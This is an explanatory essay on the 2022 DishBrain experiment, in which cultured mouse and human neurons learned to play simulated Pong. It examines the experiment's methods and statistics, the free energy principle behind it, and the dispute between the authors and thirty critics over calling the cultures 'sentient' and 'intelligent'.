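# The dispute over calling neurons in a dish "sentient": the DishBrain paper, its critics and the authors' reply

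## The experiment: what the neurons did in the simulated game of Pong (2021–2022)

In October 2022 the journal *Neuron* published an experiment in which brain cells grown in a dish moved the paddle in a simulated game of Pong. The authors used the word "sentience" in their title and defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions". Five months later, thirty neuroscientists objected in the same journal, and the authors replied in that issue.

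The technique predates DishBrain. Researchers take neurons from an embryonic brain, separate them, and let them reconnect on a chip whose electrodes can both record and deliver electrical activity. In a closed loop, the cells' activity changes a simulated world, and the state of that world determines the next stimulation. In their review *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction*, Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to 1997, when Steve Potter's group proposed letting a culture steer a simulated animal. By 2008, Douglas Bakkum, Potter and a colleague had trained living cultures to guide such an animal toward chosen areas. According to Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, Potter's dishes held rat neurons and dozens of electrodes, while DishBrain had thousands of electrodes and also used human cells.

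That system, DishBrain, came from Cortical Labs, a start-up in Melbourne. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, led the work with his colleague Andy Kitchen, and they described it with eight co-authors in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Nhi Tran, Forough Habibollahi, Moein Khajehnejad, Bradyn Parker, Anjali Bhat and Ben Rollo contributed from universities and institutes in Melbourne and London. The other co-authors were Adeel Razi, of Monash University and University College London, and Karl Friston, the University College London neuroscientist whose theory the experiment was meant to test.

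Eight of the ten authors had posted a preprint, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2021), on 3 December 2021. It had the same title, so the word "sentience" had been public for ten months, and had stayed in the title through peer review, when the journal version appeared on 12 October 2022.

According to the journal version, Razi helped conceive the study with Kagan, Kitchen and Friston, and helped review and edit the text. Kagan wrote the first draft. Kagan and colleagues declared that he was an employee of Cortical Labs, and that he and Kitchen owned shares in the company and held an interest in related patents. They also declared that Habibollahi and Khajehnejad had received funding from the company for the work.

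### One cycle of the game

The team used two kinds of cortical cell: neurons from mouse embryos, about 800,000 to a chip, and human neurons grown from reprogrammed skin cells. Each chip had some 26,000 electrodes, of which the system could read 1,024 at a time. It stimulated the cells through only eight. A cycle ran like this:

1. The computer translated the ball's position into pulses. The choice of electrode depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 Hz (four pulses a second) at the far wall to 40 Hz at the paddle's wall.
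2. Every 10 milliseconds the computer counted the electrical spikes in two "motor regions" of the culture. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. The paddle's new position changed the next pulses, which closed the loop.
4. After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 Hz for 100 milliseconds, and play went on.
5. After a miss, the electrodes fired at random places and random moments, averaging 5 Hz, for 4 seconds and at twice the usual voltage. A pause followed, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

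The motor regions were in the same place on every chip, regardless of what the cells there were doing, so a culture had to change its firing to play better. The software did help in one way, by rescaling activity in the two regions toward a common rate, because few cultures are equally active on both sides and an uneven one would drive the paddle straight to a wall.

The recording electrodes can register a stimulating pulse as a spike, so the signal representing the ball could move the paddle without any help from the cells, producing a false result. In pilot work, the team found that its first method of filtering out these artefacts was failing. It switched to a cruder method that ignored all motor activity whenever the chip was stimulating.

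### Why unpredictable feedback should teach a culture anything

Animal trainers use rewards, but nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) points this out, but Friston's theory implies that there is something the neurons should avoid.

The free energy principle concerns any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. The inside and outside of the system influence each other only through a boundary, the Markov blanket, made up of sensory states (here, roughly, the stimulation) and active states (the motor activity). According to the principle, such a system behaves as if it had a model of what causes its inputs and were trying to keep those inputs unsurprising. Surprise here is a technical term and involves no feeling. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*)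 is the probability of *o* under the model. *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect* uses blood pressure as an example. An animal's body in effect "expects" its blood pressure to stay within a narrow range, and readings outside that range are both surprising in this sense and dangerous.

Computing *p*(*o*) exactly would mean summing over every hidden cause *s* that might have produced the observation. The theory therefore works with a guess about the causes, *q*(*s*), and a quantity called variational free energy:

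$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)] = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)] - \ln p(o) \;\geq\; -\ln p(o)$$

The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the guess is from the best possible one. It is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than the surprise. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that minimising free energy in general lowers only this upper bound, although writers on the subject often conclude that it minimises surprise itself.

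Active inference is the part of the theory that deals with behaviour. A system can reduce free energy by revising its predictions or by acting so that its inputs match them. Invented numbers can illustrate why acting matters in Pong. The signal after a hit is always the same, so a model that has received it often might give it a probability of 0.95. Its surprise is then −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. For the signal after a miss, suppose each pulse is equally likely to land on any of the eight electrodes. The surprise is then −ln(1/8), or about 2.08 per pulse, which is about forty times as much. Over the twenty pulses of a four-second burst, the total is about 42.

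As long as the locations are random, no model can bring the average surprise below 2.08, however much the culture practices. If the culture's guess about the causes is also poor, with a divergence of 0.5, free energy is 2.58 per pulse. A better guess can remove the 0.5, but the culture can avoid the remaining 2.08 only by hitting the ball, which prevents the bursts. This led to the prediction that cultures would learn to play Pong without any reward.

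Friston and colleagues later simulated this. Their program began with no information about a small Pong world and received random input whenever it missed. After 512 time steps, its model had linked misses with ambiguous input, and it chose moves that avoided them, though it struggled on a harder board. The simulation shows that the principle is enough to make a program built on it play Pong, but living cells might do so in some other way.

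### The main experiment

Kagan and colleagues analysed 399 sessions of 20 minutes each.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Source | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cells | A living culture receiving the game signals | 9 cultures | 101 |
| Human cells | A living culture receiving the game signals | 11 cultures | 138 |
| Medium only | Electrical noise on a chip with nutrient fluid and no cells | 6 chips | 80 |
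| Rest | A living culture receiving no signals | 20 cultures | 42 |
| Simulated | Random noise in software | 3 random seeds | 38 |

The main measure was rally length, the number of hits before a miss, compared between the first 5 minutes and the remaining 15. Rallies grew significantly longer in both groups of cultures that played the game and in none of the controls. In the last 15 minutes, both groups also had longer rallies than every control group. They missed the opening serve less often than at the start and had more "long rallies", defined as more than three hits in a row.

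Faster paddle movement does not explain the improvement, because the simulated players moved the paddle most and did no better than the other controls. Human kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, showed no learning either.

Human cultures initially played worse than the mouse cultures, the chips without cells and the simulated players. Kagan and colleagues suggest this was due to poor early control or perhaps exploration. Either way, part of the human cultures' improvement was recovery from a bad start. The cultures' advantage over controls was inconsistent on the secondary measures. Mouse cultures missed no fewer opening serves than chips without cells, and according to the main text, the simulated players were the only controls that had fewer long rallies than the human cultures.

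The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The p-value for the improvement in rally length by human neurons is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the 239 sessions with living neurons came from only twenty cultures, and repeated sessions from one dish are not independent evidence. The team did not randomise the experiments or blind the investigators during testing, reasoning that experimenter bias could not affect such a controlled environment. It did blind the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

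A follow-up study with several of the same authors found the same pattern. In *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024) compared 174 sessions using human cells and 110 using mouse cells with three standard learning algorithms. Rallies lengthened significantly for the cells but not for the algorithms, though each algorithm had only 70 rallies to learn from, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. The study supports the finding that cultures improve within a session, but it comes from the group that built the system.

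### Changing the feedback

If unpredictability drives the learning, removing it should stop the learning. In a second experiment, with 486 sessions over three days, Kagan and colleagues compared three conditions. The *stimulus* condition kept the signals described above. In the *silent* condition, the cells received no signal after a hit. After a miss, all stimulation stopped for a matching period, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. In the *no-feedback* condition, the cells still received the ball's position, but a missed ball bounced off the back wall and play continued.

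Only the stimulus group improved significantly over a session, measured against the same cultures at rest. In the last 15 minutes it had the longest rallies, followed by the silent group and then the no-feedback group. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to improve play, and misses also had to have a consequence.

It remains uncertain what that something is. A few seconds of silence is about as predictable as an input can be, so a culture that avoids surprise would seem to have no reason to avoid it. Kagan and colleagues answer that the random restart still makes a miss less predictable than a hit. That is a fair interpretation of the silent group's middling result, but they offered it after the fact, and the group did not improve significantly over the session.

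The team also measured the entropy of the cultures' firing (how irregular it was) as a proxy for surprise. As the theory predicts, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random stimulation. But it also rose after silence, to a higher level than after random stimulation, even though the cells learned less from silence.

The signals after a hit and after a miss differed in frequency, voltage and duration as well as predictability, and any of these differences can change the connections between neurons. Kagan and colleagues mention that the fast, regular pulses may have stabilised connections and the random ones disrupted them. They offer this as a possible mechanism behind the free energy account, but it could explain the results equally well without that account. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN institute in Japan who has published with Friston on cultured neurons,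 told Scientific American it was not yet clear whether the cells were acting to make their environment predictable or responding to some other aspect of the signals.

Kagan and colleagues concede much of this. They call their conclusions about the closed loop tentative because the statistics of the stimulation differed between conditions, and they describe the support for the theory as "not conclusive". They could not test what happens when the feedback arrives late or is unrelated to the cells' activity. The second test matters most, because giving a culture the same bursts at moments unrelated to its misses would show whether it learned from the consequence of missing or merely from the stimulation. The learning also did not last reliably, and cultures appeared to start again with each new session.

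The data show that, over a 20-minute session, cultures of mouse and human neurons came to return a simulated ball more often than they had at first, and more often than empty chips, unstimulated cultures or random noise. They improved when hits and misses had different electrical consequences, but not when a miss had none.

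## What the authors meant by "sentience", and what the public read (October 2022)

Kagan and colleagues did not need the word "sentience" to report these results, and they rarely used it. "Sentience" or "sentient" appears in the title and in four places in the main text, but not in the abstract, the highlights or the one-sentence summary on the first page. The abstract instead uses a term they coined, "synthetic biological intelligence".

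The definition comes early in the introduction, where Kagan and colleagues propose that the cultures would meet "the formal definition of sentience": being "responsive to sensory impressions", to which they add "through adaptive internal processes". In the next paragraph they name two processes that "sentient behavior in an intelligent system" requires:

- **Learning.** The system must learn how its surroundings affect its internal states, and how its internal states affect its surroundings.
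- **Inference.** It must work out from its sensory states when to adopt a particular activity, and what its actions will do to the environment.

For a culture playing Pong, learning would mean picking up how the pulses it receives depend on its own firing, and inference would mean using the current pulses to determine how to fire next.

The word then appears in a description of active inference as a theory of "sentient systems". In the conclusion, the authors write that they have "demonstrated" that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

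So by the end, the paper treats the proposal in its introduction as demonstrated, although the results section describes no test as a test of sentience. The two requirements do not fully justify this change, because Kagan and colleagues present them as necessary for sentient behaviour but do not say they are sufficient. The evidence for them is also uneven. Longer rallies are evidence of learning, but the claim that the cultures *inferred* anything is an interpretation based on the free energy principle, and Kagan and colleagues leave the study of cultures "with a generative model" (a model of how hidden causes produce their inputs) to future work.

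### Where the definition came from

For what they call the formal definition of sentience, Kagan and colleagues cite *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020), a philosophical essay that Friston wrote with the philosopher Wanja Wiese and the sleep researcher Allan Hobson. Friston, Wiese and Hobson use the word in this same sense, which they identify as the dictionary's, and not "in the philosophy of mind sense", which they describe as the capacity to perceive or experience subjectively. In their sense, a system is sentient if some of its states are sensory states. Its internal states then respond to those sensory states by construction, "and thus the dictionary definition is fulfilled".

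"Sensory state" is itself a technical term, and it depends on the Markov blanket, the boundary between a system and its surroundings. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* uses a bacillus as one of its examples. The chemistry inside the bacterium is the internal state *μ*, the fluid around it is the external state *η*, and the membrane and the protein filaments that act on it make up the blanket *b*. The defining condition is

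$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\, p(\mu \mid b)$$

In words, once the state of the blanket is known, the outside carries no further information about the inside.

For example, suppose a receptor on the bacterium's surface is occupied 90% of the time when there is sugar nearby and 10% of the time when there is none, and an enzyme inside is active 80% of the time when the receptor is occupied and 20% of the time when it is empty. An observer who knows only that there is sugar nearby should put the chance that the enzyme is active at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Without sugar, the chance is 0.26. But if the observer can see that the receptor is occupied, the chance is 0.8 whether or not there is sugar, because sugar affects the enzyme only through the receptor.

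The receptor is a sensory state, because the outside influences it and the inside does not. The inside, but not the outside, influences active states such as the filaments. None of this requires a nervous system. *Markov blankets in the brain* calls "sensory" and "active" "simply names for statistical constructs". Razi had used the same scheme before DishBrain, in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020), which also treats a cell's outer membrane as its Markov blanket.

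A single bacterium is therefore sentient in the 2020 sense. Friston, Wiese and Hobson accept this because they don't think it implies much about minds. They ask whether every system with a Markov blanket has a mind, or is conscious, and reply that "the formalism itself does not answer these questions". They point out that one can describe a lectern as believing that the best way to persist is to do nothing, even though the lectern believes nothing. They hope the formalism will help explain how consciousness arose, but they explicitly distinguish sentience from consciousness in their definitions.

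Kagan and colleagues adopted the definition but left out the disclaimer, and they never said in the paper that "sentience" was not meant to include experience. The title gave no hint of this. Careful readers of the paper might have suspected it because the definition does not mention experience, but they had to look up the citation to be sure.

### How much the definition demands

Friston uses more than one threshold for sentience in his writing. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) tie sentience to behaviour that rests on inference, but warn that such behaviour "can be so elemental as to be trivial". Their example is a thermostat, which registers one quantity and can do only one thing about it. To an observer with a richer model of the world, such as a person, it therefore shows only a weak sort of sentience. On this account,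 whether sentience is weak or strong depends partly on how one system makes sense of another.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues also describe a case much more demanding than merely having a receptor, which they call a "strange" particle ("particle" is their word for anything with a Markov blanket). Its internal states have no direct access to its own actions, so it has to infer those actions from their sensory consequences, as it infers everything else. Such a system looks as if it has agency, and they suggest that this may be the right kind of particle for describing sentient behaviour.

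The DishBrain paper and its source therefore offer three standards: having sensory states, responding through adaptive internal processes, and learning and inferring. The choice of standard matters because the control cultures also meet some of them.

| System | Has sensory states | Responds adaptively | Learns and infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Responds, but does not change with experience | No |
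| Culture at rest, with no signals | Yes | Had no game signals to respond to | No improvement |
| Culture with ball signals but no feedback | Yes | Almost certainly responds; adaptation not shown | No improvement |
| Culture playing with full feedback | Yes | Yes | Learned within a session; inference not measured directly |

A culture at rest counts as having sensory states because its cells still have membranes and keep exchanging chemicals with the surrounding fluid when the electrodes send no signals. By the same reasoning, the electrically inactive kidney cells used as another control would also count.

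The middle standard is harder to apply because Kagan and colleagues do not say what "adaptive" means in their defining sentence. If any lasting change that the input causes in the cells counts as adaptive, the cultures without feedback may well have met the standard, since stimulation can alter the connections between neurons. If the change has to improve how the culture copes with its environment, those cultures showed no sign of meeting the standard, and it becomes hard to distinguish from learning.

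The main finding of the experiment, that rallies grew longer when misses had consequences, bears mainly on learning. Neurons were already known to respond to electrical pulses. If "exhibit sentience" in the title means responding to input, it is also true of cultures that learned nothing. If it means learning, it repeats the word "learn" in the same title. The phrase could add a claim about inference, but that claim has the least direct evidence.

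None of the three standards concerns experience. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, note that "sentience" sometimes refers to the capacity for any subjective experience and sometimes to the capacity for experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. Kagan and colleagues measured only play and electrical activity. Their experiment was not designed to test whether the cultures had either capacity, and it gives no evidence that they did.

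### The press release and the news

The publicity firm Science in Public issued a press release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, on 12 October, the day the paper was published. In it, Kagan speaks cautiously of "something that resembles intelligence". Adeel Razi, director of Monash University's Computational & Systems Neuroscience Laboratory, goes further and describes a task in which the cultures "exhibit sentience – by controlling the paddle to return the ball via sensing". The release explains the term only in the words after the dash. It does not include the paper's definition or the disclaimer from the 2020 essay.

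Friston comes closest to a disclaimer there when he remarks that "these mini brains have no sense of reward and punishment". He meant that one cannot train them as one trains a pet, but a reader who takes sentience to be the capacity for good and bad experiences could fairly conclude that he was denying what a co-author had just asserted.

Kagan also used the word. In publicity material that SciTechDaily republished, he says the research touches on what it means to be human and what it means "to process information and be sentient in an ever-changing, dynamic world". He seems to be using "sentient" there in a sense that would not apply to a thermostat.

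The news agency AFP used the word "sentient" with some care. In an early version of its story, which Malay Mail (2022) ran on 13 October, AFP wrote that the cells "could be capable of" intelligent and sentient behaviour. In the version published three days later as Medical Xpress' *'Sentient' brain cells in dish learn to play video game* (2022), the cells were demonstrating such behaviour, though AFP attributed this to the researchers and kept the quotation marks. AFP also gave its readers a clearer limit on the claim than readers of *Neuron* got. It reported that the team defined "sentient" as able to sense and respond to sensory information in a dynamic way, and that they "drew the line" at "conscious". But AFP explained "conscious" as awareness of being, and an animal might feel pain without being aware of its own existence. A system that is not conscious in AFP's sense could therefore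 still be sentient in the experiential sense.

Coverage further from the source left out the qualifications. The Western Journal ran the headline *Scientists Grew A 'sentient Human Brain' And Taught It To Play Video Games*, though the "brain" was a flat layer of cells, which in some dishes came from mice.

In a BBC story of 12 October, Kagan defended the term "sentient": "We could find no better term to describe the device." He explained that the device takes in information from outside, processes it and responds in real time. In the same story, the neuroscientist Dean Burnett preferred to call it a "thinking system". Kagan's defence is not very convincing, since he and his co-authors used other terms in their own abstract. His explanation also leaves out the learning and describes only a response. Burnett's alternative has a similar weakness, because most people would assume that a thing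 that thinks has a mind.

Jon Hamilton reported the experiment for the American broadcaster NPR without calling the cells sentient, in a story that the member station Michigan Public published as *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong* (2022). The story still used mental terms, saying that brain cells "want" to predict their surroundings and that at first the cells "didn't understand" the signals. Kagan told Hamilton that a cockroach that hit the ball twice as often as it missed would be impressive, but the cultures did not play that well on average. According to the paper's supplement, in the last 15 minutes of a session the human cells made about 1.13 hits for each miss and the mouse cells 1.02, against 0.80 to 0.87 for the controls. Steve Potter, whose group had connected cultures to simulated animals years earlier, told Hamilton that the learning such systems can manage is "quite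 rudimentary right now".

### The first expert comments

Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, commented on the paper for the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with expert opinion. In its *expert reaction*, she called the work "robustly conducted" and said the results were no surprise, since networks of neurons in the brain also learn by adapting to sensory input. She added that the dishes showed simple circuit responses, "not SciFi style intelligence". AFP quoted her, and her remarks probably helped calm the coverage, but she did not discuss "sentience".

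Two days after the DishBrain paper was published, the neurologist Steven Novella criticized its title in NeuroLogica Blog's *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022). He argues that even "playing Pong" is a metaphor, because the network received stimulation and its responses changed, and a computer could have displayed the same exchange in hundreds of other ways. He finds the paper's title "far more misleading" and writes that the network is at no point "thinking or feeling anything" and has no idea what it is doing.

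Novella's criticism shows how a well-informed reader understood the title, but he does not address the definition Kagan and colleagues gave. He takes sentience to involve thought and feeling, and they had defined it without either. He also wrongly credits the team with being the first to close the loop between stimulus and response in a dish, which Potter's group had done by 2008.

Jonathan Pugh, an Oxford ethicist, focused on the ambiguity of the word "sentient". In *Brain Cells, Slime Mould, and Sentience Semantics*, a 14 October post on the Practical Ethics blog, he observes that Kagan's description of the device also fits many AI systems and slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain. When researchers laid out food for slime mould in a miniature copy of a real urban area, it grew a network much like the area's transport system. Few gardeners would hesitate to dig it up, and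 Pugh thinks this is because it is very doubtful that slime mould can feel anything.

For Pugh, that capacity was what mattered morally, because only a being with subjective experience can suffer. He granted that concepts matter more than labels, but people act on the label "sentience". That same year, Britain had passed an Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act to protect vertebrates, as well as octopuses, crabs and their relatives, from suffering. In ordinary English, calling a culture sentient suggests that it may have a claim to similar protection. Pugh thought that the network played Pong and that "we have no reason to believe that it enjoyed doing so".

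A later guest post on the same blog suggests how strong the ordinary meaning is. In *Could Laboratory Created Brains in the Future have Moral Status?*, McGuire uses "sentient" to mean able to feel, despite having read Pugh's essay on the word's ambiguity. McGuire summarises Pugh as concluding that the cultures "are not sentient", because they lack phenomenal consciousness. Pugh had not put it that way; he doubted that the cultures had experiences and complained that the word covers several different abilities.

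## The two letters in Neuron: the critics' objections and the authors' answers (March 2023)

Novella and Pugh had raised their objections on blogs. On 1 March 2023, *Neuron* published a letter by Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, which challenged the DishBrain paper's concluding claim that the cultures "display intelligent and sentient behavior". They wrote that the paper had drawn a lot of positive coverage and also "a widespread negative reaction from the scientific community", which they considered legitimate. All ten DishBrain authors signed the reply on the next two pages, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023).

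The critics' letter lists its thirty names alphabetically, which is why Fuat Balci comes first. Ilya Monosov, of Washington University in St. Louis, and Emmanuel Procyk, of a brain research institute in Lyon, wrote the letter and were its corresponding authors. According to its declaration of interests, the other twenty-eight were "signers" who commented on the draft. Monosov and Procyk declared no related patents or interests, and nobody asked the signers about theirs. Thirteen of the thirty worked in France and ten in the United States.

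Thirty people signed the complaint, but that doesn't show how neuroscientists in general felt. Josepine Fernow, a science communicator at Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, described both letters on The Ethics Blog and called the scientific reaction mixed.

The objections Fernow describes are about terms, hype and publicity. In their reply, the DishBrain authors do not defend any of their measurements, presumably because the critics had not challenged any. Even if the critics are right on every point, the cultures still had longer rallies late in a session than at the start.

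Data and description are not perfectly separate, though, since "learn" and "goal-directed" are also interpretations. The reply does not mention the missing control experiment, with feedback unrelated to the misses.

### Do the terms misrepresent the findings?

Fernow reports that the critics thought the paper's terms misrepresented its findings. Kagan and colleagues answer that their use of "sentience" was meant to be "deflationary and principled". Writers on the free energy principle give many ordinary words a technical meaning. Besides "surprise", they redefine "uncertainty" as entropy (the average surprise) and "beliefs" as probability distributions that a system updates with new evidence. In this vocabulary, "sentient behavior" is another name for active inference. Kagan and colleagues add that they defined the word in the peer-reviewed version, and they accuse the critics of equivocation,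 or sliding between two senses of a word.

This answers anyone who thinks the authors used "sentience" without defining it. Some critics, including Novella, also objected to the word in a sense the authors had not given it. But by the authors' own account, they used the word before they had defined it clearly. They say the clear definition was one of the refinements prompted by comments on the preprint, which already had "sentience" in its title.

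A definition in the introduction also can't settle how people read a title. Using a word in a deflationary way means claiming less by it than people usually do, and readers who don't know this will take "exhibit sentience" in its usual sense. The comparison with "surprise" doesn't help much, because that word usually appears next to a formula and nothing important depends on whether a bacterium is literally surprised. But people use sentience to decide which animals the law should protect.

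The authors reply that readers must judge scientific language in the context of its field. That is reasonable, but they point to theoretical biology and the free energy literature, while *Neuron* is a journal for neuroscientists of every kind, thirty of whom objected. Outside that literature, "sentient" can mean responsive to stimuli, but this is not the obvious meaning. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, a 2024 paper on the law, gives the dictionary meaning of sentience as "a capacity to experience sensation". It also mentions writers who call anything that responds to stimuli sentient, including plants.

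Kagan and colleagues also defend their usage as a way to make such concepts "testable and falsifiable". They succeed only with their strictest standard, learning and inference, which the cultures could have failed to meet in the experiment. Even cultures at rest meet the weakest standard, having sensory states, so no result could have counted against it.

Fernow raises a related worry, suggesting that it may be too early to give the word "sentience" a narrow technical meaning. Neuroscience may one day explain what sentience is, but no one yet knows what that explanation will look like.

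As evidence that others find their definitions useful, the authors cite Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023), *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*. This is a strange choice, because that paper's definition of sentience includes feeling, which the DishBrain definition leaves out. Pereira and his co-authors propose to "educate" brain organoids (small three-dimensional clusters of lab-grown brain tissue) with signals recorded in the Amazon rainforest, so that the organoids become sentient. They define sentience as the "capacity of feeling", meaning the ability to perceive a stimulus and form a feeling that guides the response. They distinguish this capacity from the conscious experience of feeling, so their sense is not simply the experiential one either.

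Pereira and colleagues cite the DishBrain paper, apparently to support the claim that any neural network can generate sentience. The DishBrain paper did not make that claim. Because Pereira and colleagues use "sentience" in a different sense, their paper supports the critics' concern about confusion more than it supports the usefulness of the definition.

The reply did make the authors' meaning better known. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 article, cites both the original paper and the reply as examples of using "sentience" to mean mere responsiveness. But it avoids the word as "more prone to confusion" than "consciousness".

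### Seventy-one definitions of intelligence

The critics also objected to "intelligent". Kagan and colleagues responded that researchers have identified "at least 71 distinct definitions" of intelligence and that their usage fits many of them. The number comes from *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), in which the artificial intelligence researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in their own field. "Distinct" is too strong, since Legg and Hutter remark that many of the definitions differ only in wording.

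The claim that the usage fits many of them holds up, but it fails to fit many others:

| Definition in the collection | Whose it is | Do the Pong results meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence means getting better over time" | Schank, AI researcher | Yes, within a session |
| "The capacity to learn or to profit by experience" | Dearborn, psychologist | Yes, within a session |
| "the ability to adapt to the environment" | World Book Encyclopedia | Arguably, for one simulated environment |
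| Ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments" | Legg and Hutter | Not tested, since there was only one game |
| "The ability to carry on abstract thinking" | Terman, psychologist | No evidence |
| Being "aware, however dimly", that one's behaviour is relevant to an objective | Drever, psychologist | No evidence |

The definitions at the top are easy to meet, since even leather boots get better over time. Drever's definition, which he offers as intelligence "in its lowest terms", would require the cultures to be aware of something, and the authors say they never meant to claim such awareness.

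The existence of many definitions shows that people disagree about the word. That doesn't support any one definition, and it is a reason for an author to pick a meaning and defend it. A critic could find a dozen definitions in the same collection that the cultures don't meet. Legg and Hutter accept that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct, but they consider some more precise and more general than others. The one they adopt requires success across many environments.

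Kagan and colleagues had a better answer in their own paper. In its introduction, they explain "intelligent" behaviour as goal-directed behaviour and offer learning in the game as evidence for it. That claim is modest and others can check it, but it still needs some care because the experimenters chose the goal. The authors acknowledge this in their conclusion by referring to "externally defined goal-directed behavior". On the free energy account, the culture itself would only be avoiding unpredictable input.

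### Did the authors oversell the work?

According to Fernow, the critics argued that the authors had exaggerated the medical and social relevance of their findings. They said that the media tend to repeat abstracts and statements of significance, that scientists then amplify these in interviews, and that overselling affects how people judge the credibility of science. They cited a 2021 paper by Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom on misinformation in and about science. West and Bergstrom connect hype with the pressure to score well on productivity measures, and they argue that exaggeration misleads researchers as well as the public.

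Journalists could find the word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper's title and in Razi's quotation in the press release, but not in the abstract. The point about scientists amplifying their own claims therefore fits this case much better than the point about abstracts.

Kagan and colleagues begin by defending their motives. They accuse the critics of a "furtive fallacy", the mistake of explaining events by hidden wrongdoing. They are right that the critics were guessing at intentions, but people can oversell their work sincerely. The authors also say that they made no claims about treatments or cures, sent the press release through the science news service EurekAlert, briefed experienced reporters, and presented more complex applications as future work.

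On cures they are right. In the press release from Science in Public, Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, speaks only of gaining insights into conditions such as epilepsy and dementia. Other parts of the release are hard to square with the authors' statement that they "took care not to oversell":

- The line under the headline promises that living neurons show "more about how a brain works than AI ever will".
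- Razi says that an "incredibly powerful and cheap biological intelligence" now seems to be within the team's grasp.
- Friston calls the system "the ultimate biomimetic 'sandbox'" for testing drugs and genetic variants, though he adds "in principle".

At the time, the cultures were hitting the ball barely more often than they missed it. The paper also makes claims like this. In the first paragraph, Kagan and colleagues suggest that a general form of synthetic biological intelligence might "theoretically" arrive before artificial general intelligence. Even with that hedge, a 20-minute game of Pong provides no evidence either way.

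The authors also point out that the core results had been public since 2021 and had attracted "overwhelmingly helpful and supportive comments". It's fair to mention that this gave potential critics ten months to speak up before the journal version appeared, but most people who dislike a preprint's title don't write to its authors about it.

The authors' only figure comes from a sentiment analysis, which classifies texts by the attitude they express. They report that less than 9% of the response to the work was negative, and that this share included "outlandish concerns" such as the creation of zombies. They do not say whose responses they analysed, how many, over what period or by what method. The source matters because a figure for newspaper articles would mean something quite different from one for neuroscientists.

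Even a well-documented figure would not answer the objection, because it would measure the tone of the coverage, not its accuracy. The Western Journal's headline about a "sentient human brain" that learned to play video games is wrong but not negative. The critics began by saying that the coverage was positive, so the figure is consistent with part of their complaint. To show that the publicity had informed people, the authors would have needed to sample news stories and count how many defined "sentient" as responsive.

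The critics also gave no figures for the "widespread negative reaction" they described. Both accounts could be true if much of the public enjoyed the story and many neuroscientists disliked it.

### The missing citations

The authors concede more on earlier research. They acknowledge that their introduction left out works the critics had identified, and explain that a research article has room for only part of the literature. They don't name the works. The DishBrain paper cites the 2008 experiments by Bakkum, Potter and their colleague Zenas Chao, but not Shahaf and Marom, who had reported that cultures of rat cortical neurons can learn to give an expected response to stimulation. *Emerging brain organoids*, a 2025 review, uses Shahaf and Marom's work to show that the idea of measuring simple learning in cultured brain cells is more than twenty years old.

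Lack of space is a reasonable excuse for a short literature review, but not for a claim to be first. In their discussion, Kagan and colleagues wrote that their work was "the first to establish this fundamental behavior in vitro for a goal-directed behavior". The title of a 2008 paper in their own reference list ends in "a goal-directed learning task". The press release went further and said that no one had stimulated such cells "in a structured and meaningful way" before, which is very hard to defend given Potter's earlier work.

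*The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, November 2023), a review that Kagan wrote with several ethicists, offers a better defence. It argues that early studies of goal-directed behaviour in cultures were not robust or detailed enough to establish learning, or had not gone through full peer review. It credits the 2008 experiments with showing that closed-loop stimulation makes networks more changeable, and "potentially" with shaping behaviour, but notes that the older equipment responded slowly.

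This is an argument for priority that specialists can check study by study. It would have been more useful in the original paper. Kagan holds shares in Cortical Labs, so he is not a neutral judge of the argument.

### Ethics and animal research

Judging by the reply, the critics worried that misunderstandings would feed ethical debates and that people would expect too much of cultures as a substitute for laboratory animals. Kagan and colleagues agree that misunderstandings are dangerous. They say they have discussed terms such as "sentience" with independent ethicists, and they cite a 2022 article by Kagan and three co-authors. The DishBrain paper cites the same article, so the authors were already thinking about ethics before they were criticized.

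But consulting ethicists does not help people who come across the word "sentient" without seeing that consultation. Readers needed a plain statement that the experiment gave no evidence that the neurons experience anything, and the reply does not contain one.

The November review comes closer. In it, Kagan and colleagues write that performing a function is not enough to show that a system is "phenomenologically conscious", citing people with blindsight, who can carry out fairly complex visual tasks while reporting that they see nothing. If they had put two sentences like these next to their definition in 2022, the ethical objection would have been much weaker.

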